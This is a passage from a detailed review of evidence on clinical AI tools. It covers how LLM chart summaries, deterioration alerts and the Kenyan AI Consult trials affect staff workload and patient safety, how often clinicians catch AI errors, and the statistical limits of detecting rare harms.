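Physicians praised the references, although they had to scroll to the end of the summary to reach them. Verma and colleagues had no group that received summaries without references, so their study cannot show whether the references improved anything. Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, but, as at Stanford, the measured times were less encouraging.

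Duke's trial of Scout found a much clearer saving. Gao and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties, who each completed five tasks with Scout and five with the record alone. The tasks imitated real work, such as preparing a patient's history for a meeting of cancer specialists. The researchers randomly assigned who used Scout first and excluded participants who already knew the patients.

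Typical completion time fell 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31 to 44%), from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes. The shorter time includes waiting for Scout's answer, and participants were told to check its work. Perceived workload fell from 32.8 to 24.1 points out of 100.

Senior physicians scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing how each participant had worked. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an average score at most half a point lower with Scout.

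| Quality of the finished task | Difference with Scout, points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

All three intervals stay above −0.5, so Scout passed a formal test of non-inferiority. The Boston study did not include such a test of accuracy. Duke's test measured the quality of written answers, not patients' health. Participants, however, rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, perhaps because they had not found the facts themselves.

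Several things could explain why Duke found a saving and Boston did not. Duke's trial had 200 cases against Boston's 64, so it could detect smaller effects. Scout's users could request the exact facts a task required, in the right format, while Boston's physicians had a fixed summary and still had to fill in the answers. Duke developed the tool it tested, and only one senior physician scored the results in each specialty, so a trial in other hospitals would strengthen the finding.

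### Which burden the studies measured

Duke and Boston measured time spent searching and reading, while Stanford measured time spent writing. Groningen's researchers also planned to record time, but the record system could not yet supply the data. None of these studies counted alarms or alerts, and they mostly examined work done away from both. For example, Duke let 213 people use Scout in their daily work between September and December 2025, and only one of them worked in critical care.

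UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes the largest trial under way, a randomised trial with 284 physicians who see outpatients rather than hospital inpatients. Half of the physicians receive Epic's summaries for 90 days, and the main outcome is their mental workload.

Shorter reading times could still reduce alarm burden, which includes the time alerts take. In the invented hospital with 116 alerts a day, a summary that saved two minutes on each alert would free almost four hours of staff time a day. Staff would still be interrupted 116 times, so faster reading would do little to relieve alarm fatigue if it comes from the number of alerts.

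The two-minute saving is also far from certain. Looking into an alert is usually a narrower task than preparing a case for a cancer meeting, so there is less time to save, and correcting the summary can use up that time. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of AI-written patient histories and found 45% not thorough enough. The pilot showed no clear reduction in mental effort. Those clinicians were preparing for appointments and could correct the text in their own time, but a nurse or physician answering a deterioration alert may not be able to.

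Only Mayo's tool starts from such an alert, and the only time reported in its abstract is how long the software takes to write the summary. Mayo could measure the effect on staff by attaching summaries to some alerts at random and comparing how long clinicians take to reach a decision with and without them.

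## How often clinicians catch the AI's errors

Human review protects patients only if the reviewer notices an error and acts on it. The studies of hospital summaries counted the errors that clinicians reported, but not the ones they missed. Counting missed errors requires someone other than the reviewer to know where the errors are. Some researchers have had a panel of physicians check the records afterwards, and others have planted errors in advance. The largest panel reviews come from primary care clinics in Kenya, not from hospitals.

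### Accepting bad advice and dismissing good advice

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, leads reviewers to miss errors. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct output, as when a nurse closes a true sepsis alert. A study has to measure both mistakes, because a reviewer who rejects everything avoids all the bad advice but also loses all the good. If a reviewer follows 60% of the good advice and 60% of the bad, they aren't telling the two apart.

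### 1,469 consultations in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years plus a supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe independently. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its record system. In this first version, clinicians wrote their notes and pressed a button to have GPT-4o comment on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. They could then change the notes or leave them as they were.

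In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. The reviewers compared the clinician's first notes, the LLM's advice and the final notes. They found a safety concern in 547 of the first notes (37%), most often an inappropriate medicine.

The advice was mostly good, and 99% of it agreed with local guidelines. Hallucinations appeared in 50 consultations (3.4%). In one, the LLM expanded "FGC" (fair general condition) to "female genital circumcision". The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%) and rated 37 of these as major concerns.

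| LLM's advice | Consultations | Fully taken up | Partly taken up | Not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 115 | 25 (22%) | 42 (37%) | 48 (42%) |
| Helpful, where the first notes contained a risk | 480 | 67 (14%) | 51 (11%) | 362 (75%) |

Clinicians included all or part of 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations in the final notes. In the second row, "fully taken up" means that the clinician removed the risk completely because of the LLM's advice. The paper's abstract gives the number of such consultations as 118, but in 51 of them the clinician removed only part of the risk.

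Agweyu and colleagues call the adoption of the LLM's advice asymmetric because clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 22% appears to include notes on which the LLM gave no helpful guidance. Excluding those notes raises the share to 25%, which is still less than half the rate for harmful advice. The LLM still helped to reduce a risk in 118 consultations, more than the 67 in which its harmful advice reached the final notes.

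Part of the asymmetry may come from the effort involved. When the researchers audited the cases rated as major, they found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The clinician could "adopt" that advice just by leaving the notes alone, whereas helpful advice required a change. Clinicians made no changes in response to the LLM in 62% of all consultations. If the LLM and the clinician make the same mistake, neither corrects the other, so trusting the tool less would not necessarily have helped.

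Agweyu and colleagues offer another explanation, that clinicians lost trust in the tool because it gave some poor advice. The LLM sometimes suggested tests the clinics could not do or medicines they did not stock. Clinicians told researchers in a parallel study that such responses reduced their confidence in the tool, and they may have ignored good advice as a result.

Clinicians blocked 48 harmful recommendations and left 362 helpful ones unused. Patients would not necessarily be safer if the software changed the notes by itself, because one dangerous prescription can outweigh many small improvements. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The ratings were subjective, and a single reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

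### Red alerts that clinicians must acknowledge

Penda replaced the button in January 2025. The new version checks the notes whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or medications. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red window appears for a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

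*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda tried to prevent alert fatigue. In early tests, missing details in a patient's history triggered red alerts too often, so Penda relaxed that rule. Because of another fault, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check, which could produce another red alert.

Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and compared the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits. The software ran invisibly for the other half, so the researchers could measure how often visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts and had to acknowledge them, although Penda's own review found that the alerts were generally of high quality.

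Penda responded by coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used AI Consult, and managers showed clinicians their own rates of unresolved alerts and how they ranked among peers. These rates then fell substantially. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult rated a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. No group received the alerts without the later coaching, so the study cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the coaching.

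### The Kenyan randomised trial

A larger test began in the same network four days after that rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the colour-coded tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

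The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then judged the reported events.

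Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, possibly because patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group.

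The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool during the earlier rollout. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and the share of visits with one fell from 45% to 35%. If control clinicians kept those habits, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

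In the trial, 14 patients with LLM assistance and 17 without it died or were hospitalized, and reviewers linked none of these events to the AI. The researchers call LLM assistance safe in their abstract, but they acknowledge that they set no non-inferiority margin and that the numbers are too small to rule out rare harms.

The notes improved. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 consultations and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failures did not measurably fall, perhaps because most primary care patients recover anyway.

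### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's outputs that came with red alerts. It rated 918 (91.8%) as fully or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 (57.3%) and not at all in 232 (23.2%).

The panel considered the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice justified in only 284 cases (28.4%). At least 634 of the other 716 decisions concerned advice that the panel considered safe or mostly safe, because it rated only 82 outputs as neutral or worse. Most of these decisions were therefore probably not automation bias. More often, clinicians did not use good advice or used only part of it.

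The panel may have been too strict. A clinical officer might skip a recommended test because the patient can't pay for it, without recording why. Physicians who read the LLM's advice before judging the clinician could also be subject to automation bias.

Clinicians in the trial, unlike those in the earlier rollout, had no extra incentives to act on the alerts. The results therefore better reflect what happens when an organisation switches on a tool and leaves people to use it. However, the panel rated safety only for red alerts. Its ratings cannot show how often the software displayed a green tick beside a dangerous plan, which a clinician would then have little reason to recheck.

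### Errors planted in a simulated inbox

An experiment with planted errors measures missed errors more directly. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises one that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions.

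Twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts and, on average, failed to correct two thirds of them, or about 53 of 80 in total. Only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, so the misses were spread almost evenly across the drafts, and one unusually difficult draft does not explain the result.

Nevertheless, 90% of the participants found the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. Their confidence was therefore a poor measure of how well they had checked. The same may be true of hospital surveys in which clinicians rate summaries they have just approved.

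The physicians were not writing to real patients, and some may have checked less carefully than they would in practice. The experiment also had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it cannot show whether the drafts led physicians to make more mistakes than they would have made on their own.

### Randomised experiments with wrong advice

Teaching physicians about AI's weaknesses does not prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

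Physicians whose advice was correct throughout scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group had correct advice on three cases. If they did as well as the first group on those, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on each of the remaining three.

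According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. ChatGPT could not mislead the others, so the effect on those who consulted it was probably larger than the average across all participants.

Everyone in this trial worked with AI, so some of the difference comes from the good advice that the second group lacked on three cases, not from damage done by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI support made a correct decision much more likely, but wrong support lowered accuracy to significantly below baseline.

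Experience gives clinicians some protection against an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists. The suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI, were correct for the first 10 images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was not an LLM, and its 30% error rate after the first 10 images would be very high for a product in clinical use.

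Physicians in real clinics may depend less on AI than volunteers in experiments do. In a trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. A classification program could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which the researchers consider compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the LLM's text. But the notes would also look alike if physicians had hardly used the chatbot's output, and the comparison did not measure what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

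### Marking the likely errors in a summary

If reviewers miss errors because they don't know where to look, software could point them to likely errors. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a program that marks suspicious passages in AI medical summaries and leaves the corrections to the clinician. Red marks show statements in the summary that the source may not support. Blue marks show source sentences that look important and seem to be missing from the summary.

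To find omissions, an LLM gives each source sentence two scores from 0 to 1, one for its importance and one for how likely it is that the summary leaves it out. The program marks a sentence only if both scores are high enough:

importance ≥ τ and likelihood of omission ≥ γ

Lowering the thresholds τ and γ catches more omissions but gives the clinician more to read. Bedi and colleagues chose the thresholds using documents in which a stronger LLM had labelled the omissions. For each pair of thresholds, they calculated the share of omissions in each document that the program would miss. They kept the pairs for which a statistical test showed, with 95% confidence, that this share would average at most 15%. From those, they used the pair that marked the fewest sentences.

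Three clinicians then carried out 75 reviews, 37 of them with the marks.

| Measure | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician found | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the clinician found or the program marked | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise to 79.0% includes every omission the program marked, even if the clinician ignored the mark. The clinicians' own gain of about ten percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In an automated check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the marks. Clinicians also corrected hallucinations about equally often whether or not the program had marked them. The program brought more errors to clinicians' attention without taking more of their time, but there is no evidence yet that the finished summaries were better.

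Checking the marks could take longer on long records. For one hospital's discharge summaries, the program marked an average of 236 source sentences per patient, about two thirds of the record, so reading them all would be almost the same as reading the whole record. The 15% limit is also an average across documents, and the program left at least one omission unmarked in 56 to 94% of long documents.

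### Warnings, explanations and source links

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families and shown with a green, yellow or red light.

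Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the loss in the earlier trial in Pakistan, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The abstract does not report whether the warnings slowed the physicians. The warnings may work less well in practice, because other LLMs can probably recognise a deliberately planted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves.

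Explanations are less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which showing the AI's reasons did not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increased trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is a concern for long hospital records, where clinicians most want summaries and the summaries are hardest to check.

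Source links help only if readers open them, and *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that health professionals may not have time to do so. It also warns that citations alone can make readers wrongly believe somebody has verified the answer. In the Boston heart failure study, summaries with links did not make physicians significantly faster or more accurate. The system in *Verifiable by Construction* instead puts word-for-word quotations from clinical guidelines beside its claims, so readers can compare the two on the same screen. However, a quotation can be genuine and still not support the claim.

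### The time that checking takes back

Thorough checking can take as long as writing. Without the marks, the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study spent 11.4 minutes on each review and still found only half of the omissions. Stanford's hospitalists spent a median of 10.7 minutes on a discharge summary before they had AI drafts. The tasks differ because the hospitalists usually knew the patients, and the reviewers had to highlight missing passages as well as edit. But a hospital still can't assume that its physicians will both save much time and find most of the errors.

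The same problem limits the savings from AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In live use, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. The software also wrote drafts for messages that needed no reply, which gave staff more to review. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the saving in that study was about 20 seconds per reply. Clinicians left about four drafts unused for every one they used, so spending five seconds on each unused draft would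 cancel that saving.

Better drafts would need less editing. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages found that AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions or included inaccurate medical details. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that the researchers' own method, TADPOLE, reduced editing by 26%. But physicians who see fewer errors may check less carefully, as the radiologists may have done after ten correct suggestions.

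The time that summaries save on hospital alerts depends on how long clinicians take to check each summary. Suppose a summary saves clinicians in the hypothetical hospital two minutes per alert, and they spend one of those minutes comparing it with the patient's record. The daily saving would fall from almost four hours to just under two. If they skipped the check, they would keep the full saving but pass on any errors in the summaries.

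## What the study designs can show about burden and harm

Ten studies cover the main ways clinicians check AI output or act on it. The Kenyan trial took place in primary care, and the other nine in hospitals or their clinics.

| Study | Where the human stood | What the software did | Measure of burden | Measure of safety | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruppel and colleagues, Alarm Advisor | Nurse at the bedside, who could change the limit | Simple rules brought up the alarm history | Alarms and minutes in alarm per bed-hour | Deaths and resuscitations linked to alarms | Before and after, one ICU |
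| Alexander and colleagues, Scottish heart recorders | Physiologist, after the filter | Withheld alerts it classified as false | Alerts reviewed; hours estimated | None | Before and after, four hospitals |
| Escobar's team, Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse, before the ward | Scored each patient's risk every hour | None on the wards | Deaths within 30 days, with and without an alert | Staggered start, 19 hospitals |
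| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team, after the alert | Scored risk every 15 minutes | Team calls, but not alerts | Deaths in hospital | Before and after, 11 hospitals |
| Gallo and colleagues, Stanford alerts | Nurse and physician, after the alert | Scored risk every 15 minutes | None | Emergencies and deaths | Patients just above and below the threshold |
| CONCERN | Nurses and physicians, who saw an icon | Scored risk from nurses' charting | None reported | Deaths in hospital | Randomised by unit |
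| Shashikumar and colleagues, UC San Diego | Nobody in the test; a nurse in live use | LLM searched notes to help decide which alerts to withhold | False alerts per patient-hour | Sensitivity, but no patient outcomes | Silent test on live data |
| Herasevich and colleagues, Mayo Clinic | Remote clinician, after the alert | LLM summarised the record | Software's running time | Panel's ratings of summaries | No comparison group |
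| Stanford discharge drafts | Physician, who edited the draft | LLM wrote a draft every night | Writing time, burnout | Physicians' ratings of possible harm | Pilot, one unit |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenyan trial | Clinician, while writing notes | LLM commented on diagnosis and treatment | Length of consultation | Treatment failure within 14 days | Randomised by clinician |

In all ten studies, clinicians still made the final decisions about patients, and no researchers compared the same AI with and without its reviewer. The best evidence on burden and the best evidence on safety come from different studies. The Alarm Advisor, Scottish and San Diego researchers counted alarms or alerts but learned little or nothing about what happened to patients. The Kaiser and CONCERN researchers counted deaths in very large groups, but there are no figures for the staff time their alerts took. Only the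 Kenyan researchers used random assignment and measured both burden and safety. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the LLM, but the tool gave advice on treatment and did not filter alarms.

These studies are still more informative than most. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, only 5% of which used real patient data.

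The percentage reductions in the table are hard to compare. Alarm Advisor cut alarms by 2.8%, or 0.18 per bed-hour. The San Diego system cut false sepsis alerts by 75%, or about 0.025 per patient-hour, which is one seventh as many. But a nurse can silence a monitor in seconds, while a sepsis alert may take several minutes and also involve a physician. Researchers would need to measure staff minutes to determine which reduction eased the burden more.

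### Rare harms

When reviewers find no harmful summaries in a sample, the true rate can still be well above zero. If each summary has a probability p of being harmful, the chance that all n summaries in a sample are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three.

If reviewers find no harm in 200 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a year would have about 150 harmful ones. To bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 summaries without finding a harmful one.

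The same limit applies to filters that miss nothing in a test. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* (2026) describes a filter for pacemaker and defibrillator alerts that kept every true atrial arrhythmia in an external test, provided clinicians relied on it only when it was more than 95% certain. If such a test included 100 true arrhythmias, a filter that kept them all could still have a true miss rate of up to 3%.

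The rule also assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers notice every harmful case. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, unaided clinicians found only about half of the omissions in AI summaries. If reviewers recognise half of the harmful summaries, 200 reviews that find no harm provide only as much evidence as 100 reviews with perfect detection, and the upper limit doubles to 3%.

A Kenyan example shows how far off a small audit can be. OpenAI reports that Penda Health checked 100 outputs from the first version of its AI Consult tool and found none that were harmful. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs was 3%. But a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 consultations that used the same version and found potentially harmful advice in 7.8%. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful advice only about once in 3,500 attempts,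 so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently. Korom and colleagues write that Penda scored outputs from 1 to 5 and gave a 1 to actively harmful advice, including advice to order unnecessary tests. That definition is broad, but Penda's reviewers may have applied it leniently. The later panel rated 2.5% of the outputs as major concerns. If Penda's reviewers counted only errors that serious, they would have had about an 8% chance of finding none in 100 outputs. Those 100 outputs may also have come from easier cases than usual.

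Reviewers can also miss harm when software changes alarm settings. Ruppel and colleagues looked for deaths linked to alarm management, but if a nurse has widened an alarm limit, the alarm that might have helped the patient never sounds or enters the log. A reviewer who reads the chart afterwards may see no connection between the death and the monitor.

### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

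A finding of no significant difference is much easier to reach than non-inferiority, which takes a large trial when the harm is rare. If both groups have the same true event rate p, each group needs about this many patients:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the margin. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a 2.5% risk of wrongly declaring a harmful practice acceptable, and z₂ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of success if the two practices are equally safe. With an event rate of 1% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, the calculation is:

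n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 8,300

The trial needs about 8,300 patients per group, or 16,600 in all, even with a generous margin that allows deaths to rise from 10 to almost 15 per 1,000 patients. Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed. With a margin of one extra death per 1,000, each group would need about 208,000.

Agweyu and colleagues' trial had about 4,700 patients in each group. The odds of death or hospitalisation were 23% lower with the LLM, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94. The trial therefore could not rule out that the LLM nearly doubled these odds, which would mean about three more deaths or hospitalisations per 1,000 patients.

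The result for treatment failure, which was more common, is more reassuring but depends on the analysis. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers could rule out more than about one extra failure per 1,000 patients, whereas a simple comparison of the raw counts allows for up to about seven. With a margin of five per 1,000, the tool would have passed on the adjusted figures and failed on the raw ones, so researchers should fix both the margin and the method of analysis in advance.

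When harm is rare, missing patients can also matter more than the recorded events in a trial. The Kenyan researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the LLM group and 29 in the other group. That difference of 32 is about equal to the total number of deaths and hospitalisations (31).

The researchers excluded another 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups. Such mixing makes the two groups' care more alike. This makes it harder for a trial to show a benefit but easier to show non-inferiority, so a harmful tool can look safe.

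### What the reviewer adds

To isolate the effect of human review, researchers must give two groups the same AI and add a reviewer to only one. No published hospital trial appears to have done this for alarms, deterioration alerts or record summaries.

Without that comparison, even a large benefit is weak evidence that the reviewer helped. Deaths among Kaiser's alerted patients fell by 3.8 points, but the remote nurse could have been responsible for the whole benefit (if staff would have ignored direct alerts), added nothing, or even reduced the benefit by causing delays.

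Staff in some hospitals ignore alerts sent directly to them. Escobar's team cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated early warning score changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care. Clinicians complained of too many alerts, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. A trial of human review would therefore need to record what staff did after each alert.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) examined only patients with alerts, 2,906 in all, on hospital wards. Clinicians could choose whether to respond to the software's alerts, and they reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests on the ward occurred in 1.06% of this group and 2.07% of the others. After adjustment, the patients who were reassessed or treated were also 35% less likely to die in hospital.

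However, the clinicians decided which patients to reassess, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Timing could also distort the comparison, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, could be counted in the group without a response. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in the group with a response and 31 in the group without one. If ten of those 31 happened before staff had time to act, excluding those patients would shrink the gap from 1.0 to about 0.35 percentage points.

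Better comparisons are possible without randomisation. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026, includes a study of 218 US nursing homes that all used the same record system, though only 94 had its AI feature. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing how quality of care changed over time in the two groups. A hospital group could evaluate human review the same way by adding remote nurses at some sites while every site kept receiving the alerts.

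### Work that moves to other staff

A remote reviewer can spare ward staff many alerts without reducing the total work. Suppose ward staff in the hypothetical hospital spend six minutes on each of the 116 daily alerts. A remote nurse then starts checking every alert first, spending four minutes on each, and holds back 70 false ones a day.

| Staff time per day | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
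|---|---|---|
| Ward staff | 11.6 hours (116 alerts) | 4.6 hours (46 alerts) |
| Remote nurse | 0 | 7.7 hours (116 alerts) |
| Total | 11.6 hours | 12.3 hours |

Ward staff spend 60% less time on alerts, but the hospital as a whole spends 6% more. Review reduces the total only if the reviewer's time per alert is shorter than the ward's time per alert multiplied by the share of alerts held back. Here that limit is 6 × 70 ÷ 116, or about 3.6 minutes. Review could still be worthwhile, because an interruption may do more harm at a bedside than at a desk. But a study that counts only the ward's alerts would show a large saving even though the hospital's total time on alerts rose.

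Paulson and colleagues write that at Kaiser, a remote nurse checks the patient's chart and then reviews the case with the rapid response nurse. With about 16,000 alerts a year, each additional ten minutes of remote work per alert adds almost 2,700 hours a year.

Work can also move to a rapid response team. With RWJBarnabas's programme, the team responded in 122 more of every 1,000 high-risk stays. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers now plan to identify patients whose scores are rising rapidly. This may help patients sooner but could add more calls.

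Remote help does not always relieve bedside staff either. University of Pennsylvania researchers surveyed almost 900 hospital nurses in 2023 and 2024 about virtual nurses, who assist wards by video or from a remote centre. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Virtual nursing at 10 systems*, 57% said working with virtual nurses did not reduce their workload, although 53% said care had improved. The survey covered virtual nursing in general, so the results may differ for virtual nurses who only screen alerts.

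### Auditing withheld alerts

A hospital can estimate how many alerts its filter wrongly withholds by having clinicians review a random sample of the withheld alerts. Suppose a filter withholds 10,000 alerts a year and clinicians review 300 of them. They find three that should have gone out, or 1%, which suggests about 100 in the whole year. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 20 to 290. At two minutes each, the 300 reviews would take ten hours, compared with more than 330 hours for all 10,000.

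The hospital also needs to know how many true alerts got through. If 1,900 did, the filter lost about 100 of 2,000 true alerts, or 5%, even though 99% of its decisions to withhold an alert were correct. In *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, physicians checked all 879 episodes in the test. Excluding episodes caused by artefacts, the filter dismissed 222 episodes, seven of which were real. A filter's supplier could report either that 3.2% of the dismissed episodes were real or that the filter dismissed 1.4% of the real episodes.

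Reviewers should see withheld and delivered alerts mixed together, without knowing which is which, because they may look less carefully at alerts they know the software rejected. If they review alerts the same day, they can still help a patient whose alert the filter should have sent. A random sample will miss most individual errors, so the hospital should also examine every death or cardiac arrest for which the filter had withheld an alert.

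Alerts that a human reviewer holds back need the same check. At Kaiser, checking a sample of any alerts that the remote nurses closed would show how often the nurses were wrong to close them.

### Why incident reports miss AI errors

Hospitals usually learn of safety problems from reports by staff, patients and families. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, March 2026), explains why these reports are likely to undercount harm from AI. Patients and relatives are often the first to notice harm, but they rarely know that the hospital used AI. Staff may not know either if the tool runs inside the record system, so they may report a late treatment without mentioning the software that withheld the alert. Software updates can also introduce new errors that nobody is looking for.

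Near misses, errors that somebody catches before they harm a patient, can also easily go unrecorded. A physician who corrects a wrong drug in an AI summary has little reason to report it, and if a reviewer accepts a wrong summary, they don't know there is anything to report.

Undercounting compounds at each stage of incident reporting. Suppose AI errors harm 40 patients in a year, staff recognise half of these cases as safety problems, and they report half of those. The hospital receives ten reports. If staff mention AI in only two of them, the hospital will count two cases instead of 40.

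Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When someone uses it, a clinician from the AI governance team joins the investigation. In the example, if a flag raised the share of reports mentioning AI from one in five to four in five, the count would rise from two to eight even though the number of patients harmed stayed the same. A hospital could easily mistake this increase for a sudden rise in AI errors. The other 30 cases would still go unreported.

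The white paper draws on a workshop and discussions with experts and does not measure the undercount. Economou also works for the Duke programme that the paper presents as an example. NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, an Australian evidence summary, cautions that many recommended safeguards for medical AI are theoretical and that no health system has tested them. A low count of incident reports is weak evidence of safety, though hospitals have good reasons to collect them.

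### A trial that could answer the question

A trial of prior review would need three groups of hospital wards, assigned at random and using the same deterioration model:

- **Silent:** the software calculates scores, but nobody sees them.
- **Direct:** alerts go straight to the rapid response nurse.
- **Reviewed:** a remote nurse checks each alert and can hold it back.

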